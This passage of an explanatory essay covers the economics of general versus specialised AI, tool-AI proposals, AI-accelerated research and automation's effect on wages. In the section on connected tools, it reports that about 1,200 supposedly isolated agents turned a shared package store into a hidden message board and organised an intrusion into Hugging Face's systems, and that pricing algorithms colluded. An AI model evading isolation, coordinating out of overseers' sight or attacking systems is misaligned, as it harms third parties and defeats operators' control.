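With the same coordination, a rival firm of six generalists with 4 in both skills produces only 11.0 units per worker, although each generalist outscores any specialist working alone. The generalists would need more than 5 in both skills to beat the mixed team, and with 9 in both they would beat it easily. Specialists therefore win only when workers with broader skills are less good at each one. Running more copies of a general AI does not improve its weakest skill, because every copy has the same weakness.

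Adding two coordinators to the example shows why coordination should be scored separately. Each has only 1 in every skill but a coordination score c of 0.97. A test of each person working alone would have ranked them last, and each would earn 0.70 alone. When one joins each mixed firm, the best firm size rises to seven, total output rises from 165 to 182, and each coordinator earns 2.41.

### What better coordination changes

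In the next version of the model, firms can rent copies of a general AI for 1 unit each. Making the AI more competent raises each copy's output, but an AI-only firm still works best with about seven copies. Better coordination (a higher c) raises the best firm size from 6 when c is 0.75 to 34 when it is 0.95 and 174 when it is 0.99, but output per worker at the best size only about doubles as c rises from 0.75 towards one.

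When c is above one, there is no such limit, because output per copy keeps rising as the firm grows. Suppose a general AI has a competence of 1.8, no better than a lone coder, and a c of 1.1. Thirty copies would match the mixed team's 13.8 units per worker under the formula, and a thousand would produce 20.6 each. With enough coordination, a large group of mediocre generalists can produce more per worker than a small team of excellent specialists.

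Imas and colleagues give several reasons why AI copies might coordinate better than people. For example, copies of one model can hand over all their work in progress, such as an entire codebase, without summarising it, and they have no careers of their own to advance. As AI coordination improves, people could lose their jobs abruptly. In one variant, the AI has 4 in both skills and people can earn 1 unit outside these firms. All twelve specialists have jobs until the AI's coordination reaches about 0.85. AI-only firms then become cheaper than human ones, and employment among the specialists drops to zero.

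These are results of a model, not forecasts. Imas and colleagues call the formula a little "ad hoc", and they think regulation, competition among AI providers and limited capacity would probably prevent a single giant firm. The example has only one kind of AI, so it compares human specialists with a general system. Narrow AI systems could replace the specialists, and firms could copy those too, but the narrow systems would still have to work together.

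### How well AI agents work together

Present AI systems are not good at working together. Imas and colleagues cite tests from 2025 in which teams of language-model agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks because they worked at cross purposes, lost information when passing work to each other or checked results badly. In another 2025 study, adding agents lowered performance by 39 to 70 percent on planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before. Newer models may do better.

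According to a 2026 estimate, a team's output is proportional to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so ten times as many agents would produce only three to five times as much. This power corresponds to c in the formula above and is below the 0.75 that the example assumes for most people. The estimate leaves out speed, which is a major reason for using many agents. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown nevertheless attributes less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents, and the rest to single agents working on a problem for longer.

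*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), finds that specialisation in AI teams is often superficial. The "specialists" may be one general model with different instructions, and the gains often come from working in parallel. Such teams lack the complementary skills that made the coders and writers productive together, so their poor results don't show how a team of truly different systems would perform.

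The results still point to a risk in replacing a general system with many narrow agents, because steps that one system did internally would become handoffs between agents. The problem is smaller when engineers fix the connections in advance. In a self-driving car, for example, the vision software can pass the positions of nearby objects to the planning software in a set format, without any negotiation between them.

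### Specialised and general models at the same work

A narrow system can take far less computation to build than a general one. According to *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, used about one hundred-thousandth as much computation as OpenAI's general model GPT-4. Protein structure is an unusually favourable case, however, because the problem is well defined and biologists had spent decades collecting examples of correct answers.

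Results from professional work are harder to interpret. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 test of legal research in which commercial legal tools scored 80 percent for accuracy, compared with 71 percent for practising lawyers. But the tools trailed the lawyers by 9 percentage points on questions that required judgement about context. Leading general models have also matched or beaten experienced professionals on 48 to 71 percent of tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of work from 44 occupations.

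These figures don't show whether specialised tools perform better than general models, because one test measured accuracy and the other counted how often a model's work was at least as good as a person's. The legal tools' lead over lawyers also doesn't show that specialisation helped, since a general model might have beaten the lawyers too.

AI models seem to handle short jobs much better than long ones. In expert tests covering banking, consulting, law and medicine, models scored 67 percent on tasks they could finish in one go but 24 percent on workflows with several steps. In research engineering, they scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but only half as high on projects of 32 to 48 hours. Some of the difference may come from the tests themselves, but the pattern suggests that better tools for single steps would leave much of the difficulty in place, because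 a person or another system would still have to connect the steps and notice when one had gone wrong.

Many specialised models are also built from general ones. Aguirre describes a trend towards small, specialised models that developers "distil" from larger ones by training the small model to imitate the large one. The small models run on cheaper hardware. He also suggests that a developer with a fixed computing budget might spend half of it on general training and half on a narrower set of tasks. One general model can then be the starting point for hundreds of specialised ones, which spreads its fixed cost over many uses. Users get cheap specialised tools, but these still depend on an expensive general model.

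### The case for stopping at tools

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that nobody needs a single general AI agent. He expected developers to keep producing AI services for particular tasks, including the task of developing new services, until together they could do anything a general agent could. A self-driving car that talks to its passengers, for example, would combine separate components for vision, planning and speech. Engineers could test each component separately and use independent systems to check one another's work. In his view, general agents that improve themselves offer "no compelling value" beyond what these services would provide.

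Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wants governments to prohibit AI systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Systems that lack at least one of these would remain legal. This would allow AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, because it is narrow, and a small language model, which is general but weak. Even a general system at or above expert level could be acceptable if it only answered questions, though it would need careful management. He calls the permitted systems "Tool AI", a category that therefore includes some general systems, and believes they could provide almost everything people want from AI.

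Both versions depend on four assumptions:

- The benefits people value most come from separable tasks.
- Tools can do those tasks well enough.
- Connecting the tools does not recreate a general agent.
- Governments can hold developers to building tools.

### What tools could deliver

Drexler supports the assumption that tasks are separable by noting that no single service needs every skill. A program that proves theorems, for example, doesn't have to drive a car. Aguirre makes a similar point about nuclear physics, which already has physicists who could use better tools.

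Much paid work consists of connecting tasks, and an employer may pay more for a system that does a whole job than for tools that speed up parts of it. Aguirre himself says that AI companies hope to capture a large part of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating human labour. Drexler would reply that coordinating other services can itself be a service. If people do the coordinating instead, as Aguirre would prefer for important decisions, they may limit what the whole system can do. The assumption that many narrow systems can replace one general system is convincing for a patient who wants a cure or a scientist who wants a proof, but much less so for an employer who wants to save a whole salary.

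Self-driving cars challenge the assumption that narrow tools can do the tasks well enough. Driving is a single task that fairly small systems can do with reasonable reliability, but Aguirre concedes that making a car safe enough for public roads takes extensive knowledge of the world. For instance, a driver who sees a ball roll into the street should expect a child to follow.

Drexler answers that a system can have broad knowledge and still have only one task. A translation program benefits from broad knowledge of the world, but it only translates. This is a good reply to the claim that a narrow tool must lack broad knowledge. However, Drexler also doubted that training one undifferentiated system on very different tasks would have a compelling advantage. The success of language models is evidence against this view, because broad training turned out to be an effective way to acquire broad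 knowledge. A tool with enough knowledge to be reliable may therefore contain a model that could do many other things.

Without general systems, some benefits would also arrive later. Aguirre admits that curing all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He still prefers to wait, because people could build general systems later if they found a safe way, whereas a catastrophe might be permanent. He adds that almost everyone would still get the benefits eventually, but people who died before a delayed cure arrived would not, and there could be a great many of them. How much weight they deserve depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and comparing tools with general systems can't establish that.

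### When connected tools start to act together

Genewein and colleagues describe how the third assumption could fail. A market of AI services, much like the one in Drexler's model, could turn into a "group agent", such as a fully automated corporation, with aims that none of its parts had. Specialisation could make this more likely, because specialised systems have to cooperate to get anything done.

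Pricing software is a small real example of narrow systems that together behaved like a cartel, though each one only set prices. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reviews experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. It also cites evidence of this from German petrol stations, which began using such software in 2017.

Imas and colleagues report that during cybersecurity tests in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another discovered a shared store of software packages. The agents turned it into a message board, exchanged 70,000 messages and organised an intrusion by 700 agents into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that AI systems can find connections their operators never meant to give them, though narrow tools might not do the same,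 because these agents have far broader skills than a pricing algorithm.

Drexler accepted that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that connected services might start to behave like an agent. He proposed mostly engineering remedies, such as limiting the information each component receives and keeps, and having independent systems check one another. Aguirre would keep people at the centre of important decisions. For anything a system does autonomously, he wants a numerical estimate of the chance of failure and a good reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields.

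Research on pricing supports them to some extent. The algorithms may collude because they try too few alternatives, and forcing them to explore more pushes prices back towards the competitive level. They also gained no new skills by colluding and still only set prices. It therefore seems possible to connect tools safely when one team designs the whole system and can see how the parts interact. An open market of services is riskier because nobody designs the whole, and a regulator might not know what to look for, since most kinds of joint behaviour are harder to notice than a price that stays too high.

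### Holding developers to tools

Aguirre proposes an initial cap of 10^27 calculations on the total computation behind any AI output, including training the model, and a cap of 10^20 calculations per second on running it. Developers of systems that combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be liable for any harm, even without proof of fault. They could avoid this strict liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or otherwise safe. He argues that enforcement is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. The notes for the Future of Life Institute podcast *Why We Should Build AI Tools Not AI Replacements with Anthony Aguirre* add limits on access, external guardrails and international cooperation.

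A fixed cap would become less effective as methods improved. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a system that needs ten times the permitted computation today would fit under the cap in about two years. Aguirre expects this and says the limits may have to be tightened, but regulators would then restrict ever smaller systems, which many more people could afford to build.

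The three properties are also hard to separate. Aguirre notes that pushing one very far tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. Developers could try to limit a system's ability to plan, or train it to avoid questions about what to do. But a customer wanting an autonomous agent would have a reason to undo these limits, and anyone with a copy of the model could try.

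Liability is more promising than a cap because it depends on what a system can do and the harm it causes, so developers could not avoid it by training more efficiently. It also gives companies a reason to choose safer designs before regulators set detailed standards. But it works only where courts can reach the developer, and no company could pay for the worst harms that Aguirre fears. He accepts that liability is not enough to prevent large-scale risks, and also wants licensing and international agreements.

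Commercial incentives are the greatest obstacle to relying on narrow systems instead of general ones. In 2019 Drexler considered the practical reasons for building general agents "surprisingly weak", but still expected somebody to build them unless others actively prevented it. In 2025 Aguirre listed DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies whose founders had set out to develop artificial general intelligence. Governments would have to enforce rules restricting general systems on some of the world's best-funded companies, whose central aim is to build them, and persuade rival governments to do the same.

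## Narrow capabilities that speed up research

Stockfish's chess moves are of little use outside chess, but some narrow systems produce results that other people can build on, such as the shape of a protein or the proof of a theorem. Only researchers use these systems directly, but the systems' influence spreads later if engineers, doctors and manufacturers find uses for what the researchers learn. The systems then fit the claim that a capability matters mainly when it feeds into many activities, even though they seem at first to be exceptions.

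### Inventions in the method of invention

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches published a study of hybrid corn, which American farmers had begun to plant widely in the 1930s. Breeders had found that crossing inbred lines gave seed with higher yields. No single hybrid suited every climate and soil, so breeders had to repeat the process for each region, and farmers in Alabama got good hybrids years after farmers in Iowa. Griliches therefore described hybrid corn as the invention of a method of inventing. The method only bred corn, but it led to a long series of new varieties.

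Baily and colleagues use the term "inventions in the method of invention" for innovations, such as the microscope and the telescope, that make research more efficient by improving how researchers observe, analyse, communicate or organise their work. A general-purpose technology keeps adding to growth because firms in many industries adopt it and invent things with it. An invention like the microscope can do the same even if only laboratories use it, since better research produces more discoveries every year.

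Suppose research adds 0.4 percent to a country's output each year, and a new tool makes all research 50 percent more productive. Research then adds 0.6 percent a year, and after 30 years output is about 6 percent higher than it would have been. If research costs 3 percent of GDP, weighting the improvement by that share, as premise 1 does, would give a gain of only 1.5 percent. The 6 percent estimate depends on new ideas not getting harder to find. If they do, growth gradually returns to its old rate, and the total gain is limited.

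Economists Cockburn, Henderson and Stern have argued that deep learning, the technique behind AlphaFold and language models, could improve much research. Many fields search through large numbers of candidates, such as molecules or alloys, and testing each one is expensive. Deep learning can predict which are worth testing. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas*, the three economists call AI a general-purpose method of invention and warn that firms may race to control the data each application needs.

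Forecasters disagree about whether to count AI's effect on research. In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) attributes the gap between two leading economic views of AI and science to whether they assume AI helps produce knowledge. A forecast based only on savings in existing tasks, like Acemoglu's, leaves this effect out.

### Protein structures

Determining a protein's structure in the laboratory can take months or years, and most proteins still had no known structure when Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in 2021. *Bridging Distant Ideas* summarises a study by Hill and Stein (2026) that compared proteins that already had known structures with proteins that did not. After the release, basic research on the proteins without known structures increased relative to research on the others. This is good evidence that a narrow tool changed what scientists worked on. But because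 the increase is relative, some of it may have come from scientists switching from one group of proteins to the other, which would not add to the total amount of research.

AI in general may be having the opposite effect on the choice of topics. The same review cites a study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, which found that natural scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6 percent. The most productive scientists may also have been the most likely to adopt AI. One explanation for the narrower range is that AI works best in subjects with plenty of data, so researchers who use it move towards them. AlphaFold instead supplied data on proteins that had been hard to study.

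Studies of AI in pharmaceutical research, also cited in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, find that it speeds up drug discovery, mostly for drugs of medium novelty and at firms with enough expertise to filter out false leads. This evidence is less direct because the studies cover AI tools in general and don't show how much AlphaFold contributed.

The effect may also be modest at first. Suppose a new drug takes twelve years to develop, and a company spends one of them finding the target protein's structure. Getting the structure instantly would shorten the process to eleven years. The company would still have to find out whether blocking the protein helps patients and whether the drug is safe, which usually takes years of trials. At that pace, a project that began with AlphaFold 2's first predictions in 2021 would finish in 2032, so the lack of a boom in new medicines by 2026 is weak evidence against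 the tool's usefulness.

### Mathematics in 2026

The AI models that transformed mathematics in 2026 are mostly general, but they improved far more at mathematics than at ordinary work. Their results therefore give some idea of what a great advance in one field does by itself.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. In November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are spaced.

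The results are also cheap. In October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, and they estimate very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing for each result. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, including them raises the cost per result about eleven times, to between $1,000 and $11,000, which is still far less than a mathematician's annual salary.

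A theorem, unlike a chess move, can be useful in later research. One of the papers OpenAI released six weeks before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis established a weaker version of the hypothesis, and four other papers in the same release cite that result. But Leech and colleagues rate its practical value as "none". It removes chance from some algorithms, but the versions that rely on chance are already fast.

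Computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) similarly writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical implications of any of the results in the release. One result is a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly to process sound and images. By his account, the theoretical saving on any realistic input is less than one part in a trillion. He is still confident that some of the ideas would have practical value once mathematicians understood them.

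Nobody has yet measured an economic effect from these results, and a few months is too short to expect one. Applications can come centuries later, as with the RSA system for encrypting messages, which was introduced in 1977 and relies on a theorem that Leonhard Euler published in the eighteenth century. Even the contribution to mathematics is hard to quantify. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concludes in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) that mathematical discovery has probably sped up. It reports that the number of new papers has doubled in some areas in less than a year, but finds their value hard to judge.

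### Between a result and its use

A discovery affects the wider economy only after someone understands it, notices a use for it, tests that use and turns it into something people want. If AI speeds up only the early steps, unfinished work piles up at the later ones, as code changes did when programmers adopted coding agents.

AI can speed up scientific research even if the backlog of untested hypotheses grows faster. Suppose the researchers in a laboratory think of ten hypotheses a month and test eight. With AI, they think of twenty and test ten. The backlog now grows by ten a month instead of two, but they complete 25 percent more tests. They may gain more than that if they or an AI system can tell which hypotheses are promising, because they have more to choose from.

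The remaining work differs by field. Leech and colleagues report that 42 percent of OpenAI's mathematical results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For those results, the main work left is to confirm that the computer checked the right statement, understand the ideas and find uses for them. A biologist with a new drug target still needs experiments in cell cultures, animals and patients. Better AI might take over much of the mathematician's remaining work, but it can't shorten a five-year trial to one year.

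Counts of discoveries can therefore exaggerate progress. METR's *Q* also covers security flaws in software, which AI has helped to find. Databases of known flaws have grown much faster than databases of flaws that attackers have exploited, and the acceleration is generally smaller for severe flaws than for minor ones.

Competition could also make research more cautious. *Bridging Distant Ideas* models companies that choose between combining closely related ideas, which is easier, and combining distant ones, which is more profitable when it works. In the model, AI helps most with distant ideas, but it also helps rivals replace each invention sooner, which shortens the time it earns profits. Under some conditions, companies take bolder risks with a little automation but return to small improvements with a lot of it. Total knowledge may still grow faster, because the small improvements come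 more often.

### When the tool improves itself

AI research differs from biology or mathematics in that its results can improve the tool that produced them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models this loop, treating skill at AI research as a narrow capability and economically useful skill as a broad one. An algorithm is better if it needs less computing power to reach the same level of capability. Progress can keep accelerating without more researchers or chips if

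direct effect + (effect of algorithms on narrow capability × effect of narrow capability on discovery) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1 percent change in another. The direct effect is how much better algorithms alone change the pace of discovery. It can be small or even negative, because the easiest improvements usually come first.

Suppose algorithms get 1 percent better, and this directly speeds up discovery by 0.3 percent. The same improvement also raises narrow capability by 2 percent, and each percent increase in narrow capability speeds up discovery by another 0.4 percent. Discovery speeds up by 0.3 + (2 × 0.4) = 1.1 percent in total. This is more than the algorithms improved, so the next improvement is larger in percentage terms and progress accelerates. If each percent increase in narrow capability added only 0.3 percent,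 the total would be 0.9 percent and progress would slow down.

Broad capability isn't in the sum because it doesn't improve algorithms. An AI that writes better sales letters may be worth a lot of money, but that skill doesn't help anyone design the next model. Broad capability may not accelerate even if AI research does. In the example, suppose each 1 percent improvement in algorithms also weakens their effect on broad capability by 0.2 percent, perhaps because data about messy real-world work is scarce. The total for broad capability is then 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, which is too low for it to accelerate.

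This separation depends on holding computing power fixed. In a fuller version of the model, useful AI earns money that buys more chips and data for the next round. Broad capability then matters again, because customers across the economy pay for it. One company's revenue could be enough to speed up its research without visibly changing GDP.

An acceleration could also be temporary. If AI can optimise only the processes that account for half of the computation used in training, even perfect optimisation would just halve the total. In the model, such episodes are called "growth spurts".

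### Is it happening yet?

To estimate whether the loop is strong enough, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* rewrites the condition as three factors:

return to research × gain in research effort per point of capability × points of capability from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is 1. The paper measures capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart. The paper estimates the third factor at 6.5, meaning that a 1 percent improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points. Each extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 percent.

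The actual figure seems to be about 9 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Researchers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive to reach the threshold.

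According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true return even further below the threshold. But the 9 percent return is an average over a period in which AI was becoming much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the return over those points would have been 19 percent. The calibration is a reason to doubt that AI research was already sustaining its own acceleration, but it is a poor basis for predicting the following year.

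Tom Davidson, who studies whether an "intelligence explosion" is possible, revised his views in November after METR published a report on AI research. He now thinks that better AI adds much more research labour than he had believed (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). He also reasons that extra labour has made research about twice as fast without causing a shortage of computing power for experiments, and that this rules out the strongest claims about that bottleneck. He still considers shortages plausible later, and an explosion far from inevitable.

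Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, tested more directly whether AI can invent something. It gave models a research problem for which people had recently found a good solution, a training method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The models, which had never seen this method, ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best attempt achieved only 15 percent of the human method's gain. This was one test of one invention, but it suggests that models were still weak at carrying a research project from start to finish.

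The result also bears on a warning that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, gave after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI (Zvi, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). A training method can be tested too, but less easily than a proof. A proof checker gives a definite answer at little cost, whereas a training experiment uses expensive chips and gives a noisy answer that may not hold for larger models. That could explain why AI has advanced faster in mathematics. Epoch AI's test does not show that the difference will last, since it used models older than the one behind the Riemann proof.

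OpenAI's records suggest that its progress in pretraining sped up in 2026. The company published the log-perplexity of 13 models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), calculates that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

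AI's help with research is only one possible cause of the sudden break in the data. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing power took effect at once. This explanation fits the break at least as well as AI feedback does, since feedback would be more likely to build up gradually.

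The measure also misses a large part of progress. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, predicted text about equally well but scored 127 and 149 for capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Reinforcement learning may also explain an apparent acceleration at Anthropic, which perhaps adopted the technique later than OpenAI. The blog *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced this training on a large scale, and that Anthropic's showed a similar change in late 2025.

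Data could be another limit. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using every combination of public data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If large models depend on data to the same extent, an AI that only designed better models would miss the main source of progress. But an AI could also test which data works best, and Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less in large models.

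### Research or broad automation

Most of AI's value might come from outside research, even if AI does speed research up. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue this in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They accept that a technology able to automate all research and development (R&D) would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they think it would be worth more doing ordinary work.

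They start from the premise that R&D has contributed less to growth than people assume. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. They estimate that private and public R&D together accounted for 0.4 percentage points of that, about a fifth, and that investment in more capital accounted for about half. The US also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour.

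Standard growth theory attributes more growth to research, because better technology is part of what makes new machines worth buying. If labour earns 60 percent of income, 0.4 points of technical progress eventually lead to about 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67, points of growth in output per worker once firms have invested in response. This raises research's share of total growth from a fifth to a third, which is still less than half. A reader commenting on *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a cure for cancer would be worth far more to humanity than its effect on output. Both objections are sound, but the second doesn't address Erdil and Barnett's claim, which is about economic value.

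Another premise is that companies keep little of the value their research creates, because others copy or build on it. AI companies can therefore earn more by automating office work. This is a good argument about revenue, but it applies less to AI companies' own research, since they can use a better algorithm immediately and keep it secret. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The forum reply adds that governments may prioritize chips and weapons research over consumer welfare because this research adds to national power.

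Erdil and Barnett also doubt that automating AI research alone would greatly speed up AI, because researchers need experiments as well as ideas. They point out that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7, and argue that a similar value in AI research would stop a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. The constant-elasticity formula gives a similar limit, with unlimited thinking raising research output about 8.5-fold if thinking accounts for 60 percent of research costs. But nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity in AI research, and even an eightfold increase could matter a great deal. According to the forum reply, AI could also raise the limit by improving chips, which would make more experiments possible.

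Their last premise is that fully automating research takes such broad abilities that AI will have automated most ordinary jobs first. They judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do could be done with abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six. The other four included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples.

The forum reply considers AI research a special case because salaries are very high, there is little regulation, and AI companies know this work better than any other kind. Mistakes also matter less than in surgery, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. Events in 2026 partly support this objection. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for an employee.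 In mathematics, by contrast, AI was solving problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. AI research falls somewhere in between, since much of it is programming but the experiments are slow and expensive. Medical research fits Erdil and Barnett's description much better, and a machine that could do all of a medical scientist's work could probably do a nurse's or a pharmacist's too.

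## Work and wages

Premise 4 is that influence over work, institutions and power follows from economic breadth. Economists have a detailed model of how machines affect wages, and breadth matters a great deal in it. Machines that can do half of an economy's tasks may raise wages more than machines that can do a tenth, but machines that can do every task may return wages to their original level.

### Tasks lost and tasks gained

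In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) analyse how machines change the demand for workers task by task. Suppose a parcel company installs machines that sort packages. The sorters lose that work, which is the displacement effect. Delivery gets cheaper, so customers send more parcels and the company needs more drivers, which is the productivity effect. Somebody also has to maintain the machines, and such new tasks bring back some of the lost demand for labour, which is the reinstatement effect.

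Machines that are only slightly cheaper than the workers they replace may hurt workers most. When a machine takes over a task, workers lose all their wages for that task, however small the saving. If the workers cost $100 an hour and the machine costs $95, workers lose $100 in wages and the economy gains only $5 to spend on other things. If the machine costs $20, workers lose the same $100 but the economy gains $80. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines like the $95 one "so-so" technologies.

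Acemoglu and Restrepo's "Automation and New Tasks" (2019) estimates that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones in the United States between 1947 and 1987, but made up for only about half of them between 1987 and 2017. It attributes the slower growth of employment in recent decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with fewer new tasks and weaker productivity growth. The paper infers this from industry data, since nobody keeps a count of new tasks.

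The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* blames slow wage growth on policy decisions that gave employers too much power over typical workers, and says technology had little to do with it. The basic task model can't show which explanation is right because it assumes competitive markets, in which workers receive the value of what they add. Technology and employer power could both be partly responsible. An employer with few rivals can keep the savings from a new machine, so workers are displaced without getting much of the benefit.

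### Where displaced workers can go

A small example shows why breadth matters. An economy has many equally important tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of one between them. It also has machines that could together do ten times as much work as all its workers, but only at tasks engineers have taught them. Before the machines learn anything, the wage is 1. Once they can do a share b of the tasks, workers move to the remaining ones, and the wage becomes

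wage = (10 × (1 − b) ÷ b)^b

The expression in brackets compares how much machines produce in each of their tasks with how much people produce in each of theirs. The formula holds until machines can do about 91 percent of tasks. Beyond that point, workers also do some of the machines' tasks, and the wage stays at 1.

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Labour share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
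| None | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 90% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 6.3 | 50% | 3.2 |
| 70% | 9.2 | 30% | 2.8 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 10% | 1.1 |
| All | 11.0 | 9% | 1 |

When machines take over a tenth of the tasks, the displaced workers spread across the rest. Each remaining task gets only 11 percent more people, so workers crowd each other very little, and everyone benefits from the machines' output. When machines take over nine tenths, the whole workforce moves into the remaining tenth, with ten times as many people on each task as before.

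More machines can make up for the crowding, but only if people still have some tasks to themselves. If the machines' capacity grows a hundredfold and people keep a tenth of the tasks, the wage rises from 1.1 to about 69. It stays at 1 if they keep none, because an extra worker is then a small addition to an enormous stock of machines. With an elasticity below one, the gap would be wider, since the remaining human tasks would take a growing share of income.

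The wage in this example peaks when workers receive about 46 percent of income, so pay rises as the labour share falls toward that level. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) proves more generally that, in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. The paper estimates that more automation would currently raise average wages, though it could still lower wages in some sectors and increase inequality.

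The long-run effect on wages depends on which tasks are left for people. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by complexity and assume that automation starts with the simplest. If there is a most complex task, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save. If complexity has no upper limit, wages can rise forever as long as enough of the economy's work is very complex. Otherwise, they eventually collapse in this case too. In a further scenario, a shrinking group of superstars earns ever more while most workers lose heavily. The example above has no such split because it assumes that any worker can move to any task, which is plainly too optimistic for some workers, such as a 55-year-old translator.

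### When part of a job disappears

Many workers keep their jobs after a machine takes over part of the work. Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that the tasks within a job are usually complements, since code that only partly works, for example, is not much use. This applies Kremer's O-ring model to a single worker, and it makes partial automation look better for workers than simple counts of lost tasks suggest.

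Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that workers can put the time they save into their remaining tasks. Suppose a consultant spends two hours a day on each of four tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours she spends on it, and her output is the four qualities multiplied together:

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16

Now software takes over one of her four tasks and does it as well as she did. She divides her eight hours among the other three, and output rises to 2 × 2.67 × 2.67 × 2.67, or about 38. Even software that did the task half as well would raise output to 19. But a second program of the same quality would bring output back to 16, so the value of automating one task depends on what else a firm has automated. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may have to automate several tasks together or not at all, even though the technology improves smoothly.

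Suppose a worker divides eight hours equally among four tasks, and her output is the product of the hours spent on each, or 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If software could do three of the tasks as well as she did, an index of "exposure" to AI might rate her job as 75 percent automatable. But she would then spend all eight hours on the fourth task, which would quadruple output to 2 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 64. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such indices overstate displacement when tasks are complements, and that workers' income can rise under partial automation.

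But the extra hours have to be useful. Spending eight hours on a client presentation instead of two rarely makes it four times as good, and for some tasks a correct result can't be improved. Customers also have to want better work or more of it. Otherwise, the firm may keep one consultant where it used to need two. And the consultant earns more only if she can bargain for part of the gain, so the Economic Policy Institute's point about employers' power applies here too.

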